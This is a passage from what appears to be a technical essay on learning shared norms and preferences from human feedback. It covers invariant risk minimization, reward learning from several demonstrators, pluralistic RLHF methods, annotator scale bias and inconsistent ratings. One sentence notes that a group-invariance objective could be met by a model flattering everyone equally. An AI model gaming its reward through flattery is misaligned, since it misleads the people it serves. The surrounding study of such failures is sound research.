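In the second row, the best way to combine discretion and copies is the same in both offices. Invariant risk minimization therefore keeps both, since copies make the predictions more accurate. Invariant causal prediction leaves copies out because discretion alone also passes the test. In the fourth row, the difference between the offices shows that copies are unreliable, but the distribution of approval doesn't change, so the test provides no evidence that approval has any causes. Both methods work when the two offices differ in both the cause and the consequence.

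Peters and colleagues give more general conditions for identifying all the causes in linear models with Gaussian noise. It is enough to disturb each feature in a separate source, or to disturb all of them at once in a single extra source. Disturbing one cause can also be enough if all the other causes influence it directly. Disturbing a consequence only rules out that consequence as a cause, and disturbing something unrelated to everything else, such as the colour of the office walls, gives no information.

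Some differences between sources do harm because they change how people judge. Arjovsky and colleagues allow approval to be noisier in one source than in another, but require its average response to its causes to stay the same. If the staff of one office mind leaks twice as much as those of another, discretion has no invariant weight, and a learner that requires invariance may discard it along with the shortcuts. When we vary length or formality to expose a shortcut, we should therefore have the same annotators rate the replies from every source.

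## Whether an invariant reward is a norm

We can also treat each employee's work in a dataset as a separate source. Any part of the reward that holds for all employees is then a candidate for a shared norm. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) applied this idea to inverse reinforcement learning in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, hoping to recover the experts' "underlying agreed intentions".

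### One reward for several demonstrators

In the paper's first experiment, simulated travellers cross a grid from the bottom left corner to the top right. Three groups, each preferring a different route, contribute 40, 10 and 1 journeys. (A caption gives 400, 25 and 3, but one route dominates either way.) If we pool the journeys under the single label "expert", 78% of them follow the first group's route. A learner trained to match how often experts visit each square will give that route a high reward, although it is common only because one group supplied most of the data.

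Ovinnikov and colleagues therefore keep the groups separate. Their learner turns each journey into features φ and assumes that journeys with a higher reward are exponentially more likely. Each source e has a penalty:

penalty(e) = ‖average φ in e's demonstrations − average φ that the model predicts‖².

Training then maximizes

Σ over e [log-likelihood of e's demonstrations − λ · penalty(e)].

This is the gradient penalty of invariant risk minimization, because in this kind of model the slope equals the difference between the two averages. Suppose three employees do the same jobs, none of them leaks, and their replies average 50, 100 and 150 words. The model can correctly predict zero leaks for everyone, but no single predicted length matches all three averages, so the penalty discourages the learner from using length as a feature.

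The penalty compares every source with the same prediction, so it works best when everyone handles the same tasks. An employee who gets twice as many requests for confidential files will write twice as many careful summaries. The penalty would then count against summaries, even if all staff follow the same rule.

On the grid, the reward learned without the penalty partly failed to guide a traveller to the goal, while the reward learned with it accounted for all three routes. In a second grid, five groups headed right along different paths, and learning with the penalty recovered a reward that increased towards the right. Ovinnikov and colleagues judged both results by looking at maps of the learned rewards.

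They measured performance in a second set of experiments, with five simulated robots. For each robot, they learned a reward from ten demonstrations, changed the robot's body mass, and trained a new policy from scratch on the learned reward. The table shows the new policies' scores on the true reward. The middle column shows results with a standard penalty that makes the reward change smoothly.

| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
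|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker2D | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

The invariance penalty clearly did better than no penalty, but its lead over the smoothness penalty was often small compared with the variation between runs. Ovinnikov and colleagues also chose the invariance penalty's strength separately for each robot, from more options than they tried for the smoothness penalty. The invariance penalty made little difference when the robot's body stayed the same, so it helped mainly in transfer to a different body.

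The robot experiments provide little evidence about norms because all the demonstrations shared one standard. Ovinnikov and colleagues created the "experts" by taking one trained policy per robot and adding random noise to about 30% of its actions.

### Four premises

To conclude that the invariant part of a reward is a norm, we need to assume that:

1. differences between demonstrators act like interventions, which change some influences on behaviour and leave the rest alone;
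2. these differences leave the standard of good behaviour untouched;
3. we have divided the data into the right sources;
4. whatever is invariant across those sources is the common standard.

Replacing an office's mail system changes one thing, whereas a senior employee differs from a junior one in training, clients and habits all at once. This is not a serious problem for treating differences between people as interventions, since an intervention may change several things together. It is worse if people differ too little. If one manager trained the whole staff, comparing them won't expose the habits they all learned from that manager.

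We could also interpret the differences as differences in skill. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume that we know how far each demonstrator may fall short of the best behaviour, and keep only the rewards compatible with all of them. Each new demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it. One of their guarantees holds even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal, provided the data cover enough situations. But they still assume one true reward, whereas an employee who writes long replies because she enjoys it differs from her colleagues in preference rather than skill.

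**Do the differences leave the standard alone?** Ovinnikov and colleagues allow each expert to pursue a "perturbed version" of the true reward. In their model, the chance that a step counts as expert behaviour is proportional to the exponential of its reward. Suppose two employees share a reward r but add personal terms d₁ and d₂. Apart from a constant, the logarithms of these chances then differ by

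(r + d₁) − (r + d₂) = d₁ − d₂.

So if the two employees value an action differently, the relation between that action and the expert label changes, and the premise fails for exactly the values on which they differ.

The invariance test drops any feature that people weight differently, which is useful when the feature is a personal preference. If one employee likes long replies and another dislikes them, length has no invariant weight, and we want the learner to drop it. But if one employee puts a penalty of 10 on leaks and the other puts 4, leaks have no invariant weight either, even though neither employee leaks and both would object to a colleague who did. We might say that they share a penalty of 4, but that is an extra assumption, not part of the invariance test.

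In the grid study of travellers who liked grass or rocks, Shah and colleagues instead gave each type of traveller its own weights for terrain and made only the bans common to both. Their program repeatedly estimates which type made each journey, refits each type's weights, and adds the ban that most improves the fit to all the journeys. This method allows people to have different values, but it can express a norm only as an absolute ban.

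**Have we divided the data correctly?** *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that pooled data alone can't show which features are invariant. We can adapt its example to replies that may or may not be discreet, brief or approved. Half the replies come from each of two offices, but nobody recorded which office each reply came from. The table gives two explanations of the same pooled data.

| Explanation | Discretion matches approval | Brevity matches approval |
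|---|---|---|
| Discretion is invariant | 75% in both offices | 80% in one, 90% in the other |
| Brevity is invariant | 80% in one, 70% in the other | 85% in both offices |

Both explanations predict the same frequency for every combination of discretion, brevity and approval, so more pooled data would not help.

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) proposes guessing the division by splitting the data so that an ordinary model's predictions look as unstable as possible. This works best when the ordinary model relies only on the shortcut. Lin and colleagues tested the method on coloured digits. It scored 67% on new data when shape was the invariant feature and 18% when colour was. Given the true division, invariant risk minimization scored 66% and 85% respectively. Lin and colleagues suggest using extra information, such as the time or place of each example, to find the division.

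For norms, the division also determines whose standard we find. Suppose everyone in one of a firm's two offices writes the date first in subject lines, and nobody in the other does. If we compare people within the first office, we will keep the rule, but if we compare the two offices, we will discard it. Both results are correct, because the first concerns the norms of one office and the second concerns the norms of the whole firm.

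### What invariance throws away

Some norms apply only in certain contexts, so their relation to approval changes between sources. Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance*, give an example that we can restate as

approval = discretion + c × familiarity + noise.

Clients like to be called by their first names in some offices (c = 1) and find it rude in others (c = −1). An invariant predictor cannot use familiarity, even though familiarity affects approval in every office. If each of the three terms has a variance of 1, leaving out familiarity raises the squared error from 1 to 2.

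As a remedy, Choraria and colleagues propose grouping the offices by context and looking for invariance within each group. If the offices within a group differ in the right ways, the learner can keep familiarity and still reject a consequence of approval, such as how many copies people save. But we need to know the contexts. Ten offices can already be split into two groups in 511 ways, and the number grows exponentially with the number of offices. Each group also needs enough sources of its own. By Rosenfeld and colleagues' count, ten spurious features require at least 11 sources, so two contexts would require at least 22.

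Another problem is that a norm that a minority rejects can pass or fail the test depending on how people are grouped. Suppose 90 of a firm's 100 employees mark down replies that reveal a colleague's salary, and the other 10 think that pay should be public. If each of ten equal teams has one dissenter, 90% of every team disapproves, and the rule looks invariant. If the same 10 dissenters are all in one team, everyone disapproves in the other nine teams and nobody does in the tenth, so the rule fails the test.

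A majority vote would hide the dissent. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) cites research showing that majority labels can systematically under-represent minority annotators, and that disagreement can come from different beliefs rather than poor work. We should instead record who made each judgement and ask everyone what they think their colleagues would object to. If a dissenter expects complaints about revealing a salary, that is evidence that the norm exists, even though the dissenter rejects it. We can then describe it as a norm that most of the firm supports.

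### What invariance lets through

The opposite error is to accept something as a norm because it never varies. Arjovsky and colleagues remark that "not all invariances are interesting". For example, predicting the same approval for every reply is invariant but useless. At best, looking for invariance identifies what causes people's approval, which includes shared tastes as well as norms.

If annotators in every office like long answers, length has the same relation to approval everywhere, so the learner keeps length as part of the reward. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, try to remove such a bias by grouping answers by length and penalizing the reward model if its scores are distributed differently across groups. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) addresses several such biases at once.

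Wang and colleagues' method requires someone to decide beforehand that length is irrelevant. They define "true" in a footnote as what the user believes to be true. The method can also remove too much. Making scores independent of length could remove part of the reward for discretion, because writing a discreet summary takes more words than forwarding a confidential message.

The data could correct this error if they included annotators who don't prefer long answers, such as people who have to read them on a phone between meetings. If everybody likes long answers, we need to know whether they would blame a colleague for giving a short answer that contained everything necessary. If they wouldn't, the preference is probably a shared desire rather than a norm.

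An instruction to all annotators can produce the same pattern. Suppose the guidelines tell them to prefer replies that end with an offer of further help. They will prefer such replies in every source, but perhaps only while rating, just as people enter an invoice number only when paying a supplier.

We could test this by having some annotators rate the same replies without the instruction. If the preference disappears, the instruction was producing it. If it remains, we still have to determine whether it is a norm or a taste. Comparing existing datasets is a weaker test, because they differ in too many ways besides the instruction. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), which tests whether reward models trained on one preference dataset work on others, describes each dataset as having its own prompts, response styles, annotation protocol and artefacts.

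### Training for the worst-off source

Another way to use several sources is to make the worst result as good as possible:

minimize over predictors f: max over sources e of R_e(f),

where R_e is the average error in source e. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) applies this to groups in the training data. It guards against every possible mixture of the groups, because the worst mixture always consists of a single group.

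This differs from invariance, although both methods consider every source separately. We can see the difference in the earlier example of offices where discretion causes approval and people save copies of approved replies. Approval is noisier in office B than in office A, and in a third office people save copies almost at random.

| Training | Weight on discretion | Weight on copies | Larger error in A and B | Error in the third office |
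|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 51 |
| Worst-off source | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 64 |
| Invariance | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Office B has the larger error, so minimizing the largest error across sources means fitting office B as well as possible. Copies predict especially well there, so they get even more weight than in pooled training. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest subtracting a baseline from each source's error to stop noisy sources from dominating. Subtracting the lowest achievable error in each office reduces the weight on copies only to 0.68.

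Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, this kind of training amounts to minimizing a weighted average of the errors. It changes how much each source counts, but it doesn't exclude a feature for being unstable. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) describes the difference as one between interpolating among the observed changes and extrapolating beyond them. Interpolation is enough if the next office is a mixture of the offices we know, but even then choosing the worst-off source can mislead. *Topology-aware Robust Optimization for Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) reports preliminary results in which the method favoured groups with high errors, and argues that these groups may have little connection to unseen data.

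Researchers have adapted the idea to language models. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) notes that protecting the worst-off group can hurt average performance, and offers an objective that mixes the average loss with the worst group's loss. *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses "invariant" in another sense. Its method divides the data into the groups between which the model's average reward differs most. It then trains the model to make those averages more equal, which a model could achieve by flattering everyone equally.

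Training for the worst-off source is a reasonable way to stop an assistant from serving a small office badly, but it can't identify that office's norms.

### A reward can transfer without being a norm

Ovinnikov and colleagues mainly wanted rewards that still work when the environment changes. For that purpose, it may not matter whether the invariant part is a norm, a shared taste or a common goal. If a feature's relation to approval has changed between known offices, using it to predict approval in the next office is risky. The robot results suggest that discouraging the use of such features can help.

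Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide similar evidence for language models in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. They split a model's internal representation of each answer into two parts. The reward depends only on the first, and training removes from the second anything that predicts approval. On unfamiliar datasets, their reward model picked the preferred answer 85.6% of the time in mathematics and 62.3% in dialogue, compared with 83.0% and 59.7% for a standard reward model.

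They also planted a shortcut in the dialogue data by adding a stock opening phrase to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. This lowered accuracy on test data of the same kind by 11.4 percentage points for the standard model and 1.7 for theirs.

These results support the claim about transfer, but they don't show that the first part contains only causes of approval. Yang and colleagues did not compare several demonstrators or sources. A shortcut that predicts approval could remain in the first part, because only the limit on how much information that part carries discourages it. Lin and colleagues' theorem implies that such a method must rely on assumptions beyond the pooled data.

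Better transfer also doesn't determine when an assistant should make exceptions. Suppose it has learned from every office that people approve of long answers and disapprove of leaks. One client asks for a two-line answer, and another asks for a competitor's confidential figures. The assistant should agree to the first request and refuse the second, even though each conflicts with an invariant part of its reward.

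## Varying the people: shared and personal parts of human feedback

Clients may override an assistant's learned preference for long answers but not its practice of keeping information confidential, so we need to identify which of its annotators' preferences are personal. Invariance tests discard anything that people weight differently. We can estimate those differences instead by modelling each judgement as the sum of a part shared by all annotators and a part specific to the person who made it. Whether the data let us separate the two parts depends on which annotators rated which items.

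### Crossed and nested designs

Suppose annotators choose between a discreet reply and one that leaks. We can measure an annotator's leaning by the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of how often they pick the discreet reply to how often they pick the other. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this equals the difference in reward between the two replies. Log-odds of 3, 2 and 1 mean picking the discreet reply 95%, 88% and 73% of the time.

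Annotator A rates only task 1, answering a supplier, and has log-odds of 3. Annotator B rates only task 2, booking a venue, and has log-odds of 1. The gap of 2 may arise because A cares more about discretion, because discretion matters more with suppliers, or both. Statisticians call this a nested design, since each task appears with only one person. More ratings of the same kind would not show how much of the gap comes from the person and how much from the task.

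In a crossed design, both people rate both tasks.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 |

A is 1 higher than B in each task, and each person is 1 higher in task 1 than in task 2. So the person and the task each account for 1 of the original gap of 2.

This assumes that the two effects add, so that changing the task moves everyone's log-odds by the same amount. Suppose B's figure for task 2 were −1 instead of 1. Changing the task would then lower A's log-odds by 1 and B's by 3. Statisticians call such a difference an interaction. Here it might mean that B sees no need for discretion with venues. The gap between A and B would be 1 for suppliers and 3 for venues, so we could no longer say how much more discreet A is than B without naming the task.

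The −1 could also be due to chance. A model with an overall level, a difference between people, a difference between tasks and an interaction has four unknowns, so it fits any four numbers perfectly. We need repeated ratings to find out how much each number varies by chance. With the values above, each person would have to make about 46 comparisons in each task before the interaction reached two standard errors. Spreading the comparisons over several days also helps, since B may just have been tired while rating venues.

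Whether an interaction appears also depends on the scale. The figures in the table fall by 7 percentage points for A and 15 for B, which looks like an interaction even though the effects are exactly additive in log-odds.

Not every annotator has to rate every task. If annotator A rates only suppliers and annotator B rates only venues, a third annotator who rates both can supply the missing difference between the tasks. But we would then be assuming that annotator and task effects add, with no data that could contradict this.

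### Three meanings of "shared"

Even if we knew every annotator's rewards perfectly, we would still have to decide what to count as shared. Suppose Ida, Jon and Pia judge three replies that are all discreet but differ in length. Discretion is worth 2 to each of them. A short reply adds 3 for Ida and 1 for Jon but subtracts 5 for Pia, who finds short replies rude. A long reply has the opposite effect for each of them, and sending no reply is worth 0.

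| Reply | Ida | Jon | Pia | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 | 3 | −3 | 1.67 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Long | −1 | 1 | 7 | 2.33 |

If "shared" means what people prefer on average, the assistant should send the long reply. If it means what everyone accepts, the assistant should send the medium reply, because it is the only one that all three people prefer to no reply. If it means a common set of features that people weight differently, no single reply is best, and the assistant should write short replies to Ida and Jon and long ones to Pia.

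Discretion is shared in all three senses, but that isn't enough to call it a norm, because these rewards don't show whether anyone would blame a colleague for a leak.

### Pooled comparisons count wins

Developers often fit one reward model to everyone's comparisons. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when the data omit something that influenced the choices, such as who made them, the fitted reward ranks the options by their Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by how often it wins against the others.

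Suppose Ida, Jon and Pia each make the same number of comparisons and choose noisily according to the Bradley-Terry model. The short reply then wins 59% of its comparisons with the other two replies, the medium reply 50% and the long reply 41%. The reward model ranks the short reply first, although it has the lowest average. Pia dislikes it more than the others like it, but each comparison she makes can count as at most one loss for it, however strong her dislike.

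Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. If the information lowers utility by 1 for each of 80 users and raises it by 10 for each of the other 20, it raises average utility by 1.2. But answers that include it lose 80% of the comparisons, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

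If the 20 users gained only 2 each, the average would be −0.4, but the comparisons would stay the same, provided people always choose what they prefer. This is why Siththaranjan and colleagues could prove that no method can always recover even the ranking by average reward from such data. They also found that pooling does give the right ranking when people's departures from the average follow the same distribution for every option, independently of one another. Pooling is therefore riskiest when some replies are much more divisive than others, as the short and long ones are here.

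The Borda count also depends on which other responses are in the dataset. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with two equally common types of user and three responses. Raising the third response's share of the data from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two ranks higher, even with unlimited data and no change in the users' average rewards.

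Training data can omit annotators' instructions as well as their identities. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which half the comparisons asked for the more helpful response and half for the more harmless one. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness half. However, the second model was no better than chance at picking helpful answers. They then trained models to predict a spread of rewards for each response instead of one number. The text of the responses explained 89% of the variation in the helpfulness half, 77% in the harmlessness half and only 53% in the two combined. Developers can use a drop like this to detect that the data is missing something, but not to identify what is missing.

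### Protecting a group that the pool outvotes

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proposed a remedy for people in Pia's position. They proved that a single reward model must serve some groups badly, and that the harm to a group grows as its preferences become more distinctive and its share of the data shrinks. Their method fits a reward model for each group, alternating between estimating which group each annotator belongs to and refitting the models. It then trains the language model to maximize the reward of whichever group is worst off, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

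With the rewards in the table, this rule selects the medium reply. But the result depends on where each person's zero is, which we can't learn from comparisons among the three replies. If we add 10 to all of Pia's rewards, she makes exactly the same choices, but she is no longer the worst off under the short reply. The lowest rewards become 3 for the short reply, 2 for the medium one and −1 for the long one, so the rule now selects the short reply. The long reply still has the highest average, because adding 10 to Pia's rewards raises all three averages equally. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards give a ranking that doesn't depend on such arbitrary choices. To use the worst-off rule, we would have to fix the zeros, for example by also asking everyone whether each reply is better than none.

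Small groups cause another difficulty. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that MaxMin-RLHF works poorly when the worst-off group supplies few of the ratings, because it learns each group's reward from that group's data alone. Their alternative uses the third meaning of "shared". The reward weights of group u are

θ_u = B w_u,

where the columns of B describe traits common to the whole population and w_u says how much of each trait the group's reward contains. Everyone's ratings help to estimate B, and the entries of w_u are positive or zero and add up to 1.

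Mukherjee and colleagues assume that we know each annotator's group, that rewards are linear in known features of the text, that every prompt has some chance of appearing, and that each candidate reward clearly separates the responses to at least one prompt. They then derive an upper limit on the error that shrinks with the size of the whole dataset instead of the group's part of it. If a group supplies 100 of 10,000 ratings, the limit is about a tenth of what it would be if it depended on the group's ratings alone, other things being equal. This seems unlikely to hold for very small groups, since only a group's own ratings show how it mixes the traits.

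The experiments simulated the annotators with formulas. For film reviews, the majority wanted short texts, and the minority wanted positive ones, preferably short. For maths problems, both groups gave some weight to correct answers, but the majority wanted brevity and the minority wanted detailed explanations. The table gives the minority's average score.

| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
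|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Training on the true rewards would have scored 0.81 for reviews and 0.42 for maths. Sharing helped most when the minority had little data. In maths, sharing did slightly worse once the minority supplied at least 15% of the ratings, perhaps because the groups disagreed about almost everything except correctness. With that much data, the minority's own ratings may have been a better guide than traits learned mainly from the majority.

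We shouldn't read the learned traits as norms, because different sets of traits can describe the same rewards. Ida's reward is 2 × discretion + 3 × shortness. We could also write it as −1 × discretion + 3 × (discretion + shortness), treating "discreet and short" as a single trait. In this second description, the weight on discretion is −1 for Ida, 1 for Jon and 7 for Pia, so it no longer looks shared. Requiring the weights in w_u to be positive and add up to 1 rules out some alternative descriptions, but generally not all of them. The effect of a concrete change is the same in every description. For example, making a leaking reply discreet without changing its length adds 2 to everyone's reward. We can measure this effect if everyone compares replies that differ only in discretion.

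### What anonymous labels can recover

MaxMin-RLHF and SharedRep-RLHF require data that shows who gave each label, or at least which group that person belongs to. If we know only that 60% of the labels favour the discreet reply, we can't tell whether every annotator picks it 60% of the time, or 60% of annotators always pick it and the others never do. If each person had labelled the pair twice, their two labels would agree 52% of the time in the first case and every time in the second.

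Shirali and colleagues show that linking each label to one other label by the same person is enough to correct part of the error in Direct Preference Optimization. If every type of user labels every comparison, a method that trains the language model directly can find the best policy for the average reward. But they prove that any direct method with this guarantee has to ignore the comparisons on which the types disagree. Fitting a separate reward model to each type makes use of those comparisons but requires more compute and storage.

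*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, August 2026) describes more exactly what we gain from knowing who gave each label. It assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features. If we pool the labels and count everyone equally, at most one set of weights can match the pooled choices, leaving aside differences that no comparison in the data would reveal. There may be no such set, because the pooled choices of people who each follow the Bradley-Terry formula generally don't follow it. If we know who gave each label, we can count some people's labels more than others' on each comparison, and so reach any weighted average of their preferences.

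We can check this with A and B on a comparison where their log-odds are 3 and 1. If we pool their choices equally, the discreet reply is chosen 84% of the time, which is a log-odds of 1.67 rather than the average of 2. To get 2, we would have to give A's labels 68% of the weight and B's 32%. The right weights vary from one comparison to the next, and we can't calculate or apply them without knowing who chose what.

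Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that a model trained on pooled labels gives each person the same welfare, on average, as a model that answers every question by copying a randomly chosen annotator. They estimated the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared language-model responses for the Community Alignment dataset. Some of those people would be worse off under a model trained on pooled labels than under one that chose responses at random. A model that maximized average welfare would also leave some people worse off than random choice. A developer who has individual preferences can set a minimum for each person's welfare, but this lowers the average, and someone still has to decide how high the minimum should be.

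Other information can partly replace identities. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, recover the average preference from anonymous people who each make one choice, by recording how long they take. In their model, evidence builds up in a person's mind until it reaches a boundary, and the person then chooses. The log-odds are

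2 × (distance to the boundary) × (strength of preference).

People answer faster when their preference is strong, so a quick answer is evidence that someone cares a lot. A fast "yes" from each of the 20 low-income students would show that the grant information matters more to them than it bothers the other 80 users.

The method assumes that everyone has the same boundary, so a more cautious person, who takes longer to choose, would look less interested. Echenique and colleagues tested it on simulated choices and on an experiment in which people chose between earlier and later rewards, but standard language-model datasets don't record response times yet. Even if they did, the method would estimate only the average and wouldn't show whether the people who guard secrets with suppliers also guard them with venues.

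*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) reports that personalised models can do well without users' identities. In a simulated driving task, the models predicted users' choices correctly 79% of the time without identities and 85% with them, compared with 70% for a single shared reward model. In a task with a simulated arm, they scored about 93% either way, compared with 55% for the shared model. So identities matter less for serving different tastes in a simple environment than for finding out which preferences people have in common.

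### People use rating scales differently

Two annotators may hold the same view but use a 0 to 100 scale differently. For example, one might give a leaking reply 40 and a discreet one 60, while the other gives them 10 and 90. Scores may therefore add less information to comparisons than they seem to.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, models this by giving each annotator a straight line that converts the reward model's output into that person's scores:

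score = slope × reward + offset + noise.

A line fitted to only a few of a person's ratings is unreliable, so the method moves it towards the population's line. The weight on the person's own estimate is τ²/(τ² + V), where τ² is the true variance between people and V is the variance of the estimate. Suppose an annotator's first few scores are 20 points above what we would expect. If τ² is 100 and V is 300, the weight is 0.25 and we raise this person's offset by only 5 points. If more ratings bring V down to 25 and the gap is still 20 points, the weight is 0.8 and we raise the offset by 16 points instead.

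Raj tested the method on 1,394 people from PRISM, a public dataset of ratings of language-model answers. Using one line for everybody predicted people's scores with a typical error of 25.5 points. Using a separate line for each person reduced the error to 23.7, and moving these lines towards the population's line reduced it to 23.3, 8.6% below the first figure. The correction doesn't change which answer a person is predicted to prefer, because a line with a positive slope keeps the scores in the same order. The correction does matter when developers average scores across people or use the size of a difference in training.

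Annotators' backgrounds explained little of the difference between individuals. Raj compared the fitted lines with age, gender, region, education, politics and fluency in English. Only the link between gender and the offset survived correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8% of the variation.

We can't tell from the fitted lines why people's scores differ. An annotator who gives everything high marks may be generous with numbers or may really like the replies more. One with a steep slope may stretch the scale or care more. Comparisons remove the offset but not the ambiguity about the slope, since A's higher log-odds could mean that A values discretion more than B does or makes fewer slips. To investigate, we can have both annotators compare pairs that differ in other ways, such as politeness. If A's log-odds exceed B's by the same factor on everything, A is probably just the more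 careful reader.

### Two thresholds fix the average and the spread

Some reward models predict both an average reward r for each reply and a standard deviation s, which describes how much judgements of it vary. If both replies' rewards follow bell curves, the chance that the first wins is

Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that doubling every r and every s leaves this unchanged. Comparisons therefore leave open not only the zero point of the rewards but also how much people disagree about a reply in absolute terms. (The percentages of variation that Siththaranjan and colleagues reported avoid this problem, because they are ratios.)

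Fang and colleagues prove that two yes-or-no questions about each reply are enough to settle both numbers. Suppose we ask whether the reply is acceptable (a reward of at least 0) and whether it is good (at least 1). Let z₁ and z₂ be the points below which a standard bell curve has the shares of people who answer yes to each question. Then

s = (1 − 0) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = 0 + s × z₁.

If 84% of people call a reply acceptable and 50% call it good, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so r and s are both 1. If 69% call another reply acceptable and 50% call it good, z₁ is 0.5 and z₂ is still 0, so r is still 1 but s is 2. People comparing the two replies would split evenly, even though their opinions of the second vary twice as much.

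This could supply the zero point that the worst-off rule needs, provided that "acceptable" means the same thing to everyone. Fang and colleagues did not test that, because their threshold labels came from the scores of other reward models and language-model judges. The spread also mixes disagreement between people with each person's own inconsistency, and separating the two requires repeated ratings from known people.

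### Answers with no stable preference behind them

All these methods assume that an annotator has a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many answers don't reflect any preference. They draw on decades of survey research in which people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. They distinguish genuine preferences from answers with no opinion behind them, opinions made up on the spot, and errors caused by the task, such as misreading it.

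Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in PRISM in which one person had rated two very similar exchanges. In 20% of them, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The researchers then examined 44 cases in which one person had given conflicting scores to identical exchanges. They judged that 25 had no opinion behind them, including one person's scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same reply to "Hello". They attributed 14 to opinions made up on the spot, 4 to errors and 1 to a genuine but unsettled view. Because they examined only cases with conflicting scores, these results don't show that most ratings have no opinion behind them.

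They also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful various requests are. When the same annotator rated two wordings of the same request, the ratings differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

Such errors didn't cancel out in PluriHarms, though developers usually hope they will. The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did, and leaving out the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. This doesn't show that the new verdicts are better, because someone who gives every request 100 is perfectly consistent, so the measure may favour severe raters over thoughtful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that nobody has yet shown that this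 kind of filtering improves reward models.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that annotators were careless. The Bradley-Terry model already predicts a lot of inconsistency. An annotator with log-odds of 1 has a real preference but would give the same answer twice only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for someone with no preference. However, the model doesn't explain why rewording a request should change the answer, and treating that change as random noise could lead a learner to treat a liking for certain words as a value.

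Ghafouri and colleagues suggest four checks.

| Check | What the data must include | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Over time | The same item in different sessions | No real opinion |
| Wording | Items that mean the same in different words | An opinion made up on the spot |
| Order | The same options in a random order | A careless choice, such as always taking the first |
| Related items | Several items about the same value | People understand the question differently |

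Any of these checks could miss an annotator who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "comforting." To find such cases, we would have to interview people or compare how different groups' answers fit together.

### What the dataset should record

According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), researchers usually get a prompt, the candidate responses and a label for the winner. That isn't enough to separate the shared and personal parts of judgements. The dataset also needs a stable code for each annotator (which need not reveal their name), some items that many annotators judge, and some that the same annotator judges again later.

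Suppose an office can afford 60 comparisons from each of 100 annotators. It could give everyone the same 20 comparisons (a crossed design), five in each of four tasks, and repeat ten of them two weeks later. The other 30 could cover a wider range of situations, with only a few people judging each. Ten repeats are too few to measure one annotator's consistency well, but the 1,000 repeats from all annotators would be enough to estimate how much of the disagreement is noise. The office should also record the date, the wording and the order of the options, so it can check whether these affected the answers.

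The proportions are a matter of judgement. An office that mainly wanted to personalise replies might use fewer common items, but with none it would again have A rating suppliers and B rating venues. This can easily happen when annotators write their own prompts, because each brings different tasks.

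## Who writes the prompts: confounding in language-model preference data

Annotators who write their own prompts choose which situations they judge, and whatever leads them to ask a question may also affect how they rate the answer. Developers still collect a lot of data this way. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Meta asked the annotators for its Llama 2 models to write a prompt first, much as Anthropic had done in earlier work, and described only vaguely how it selected prompts for Llama 4.

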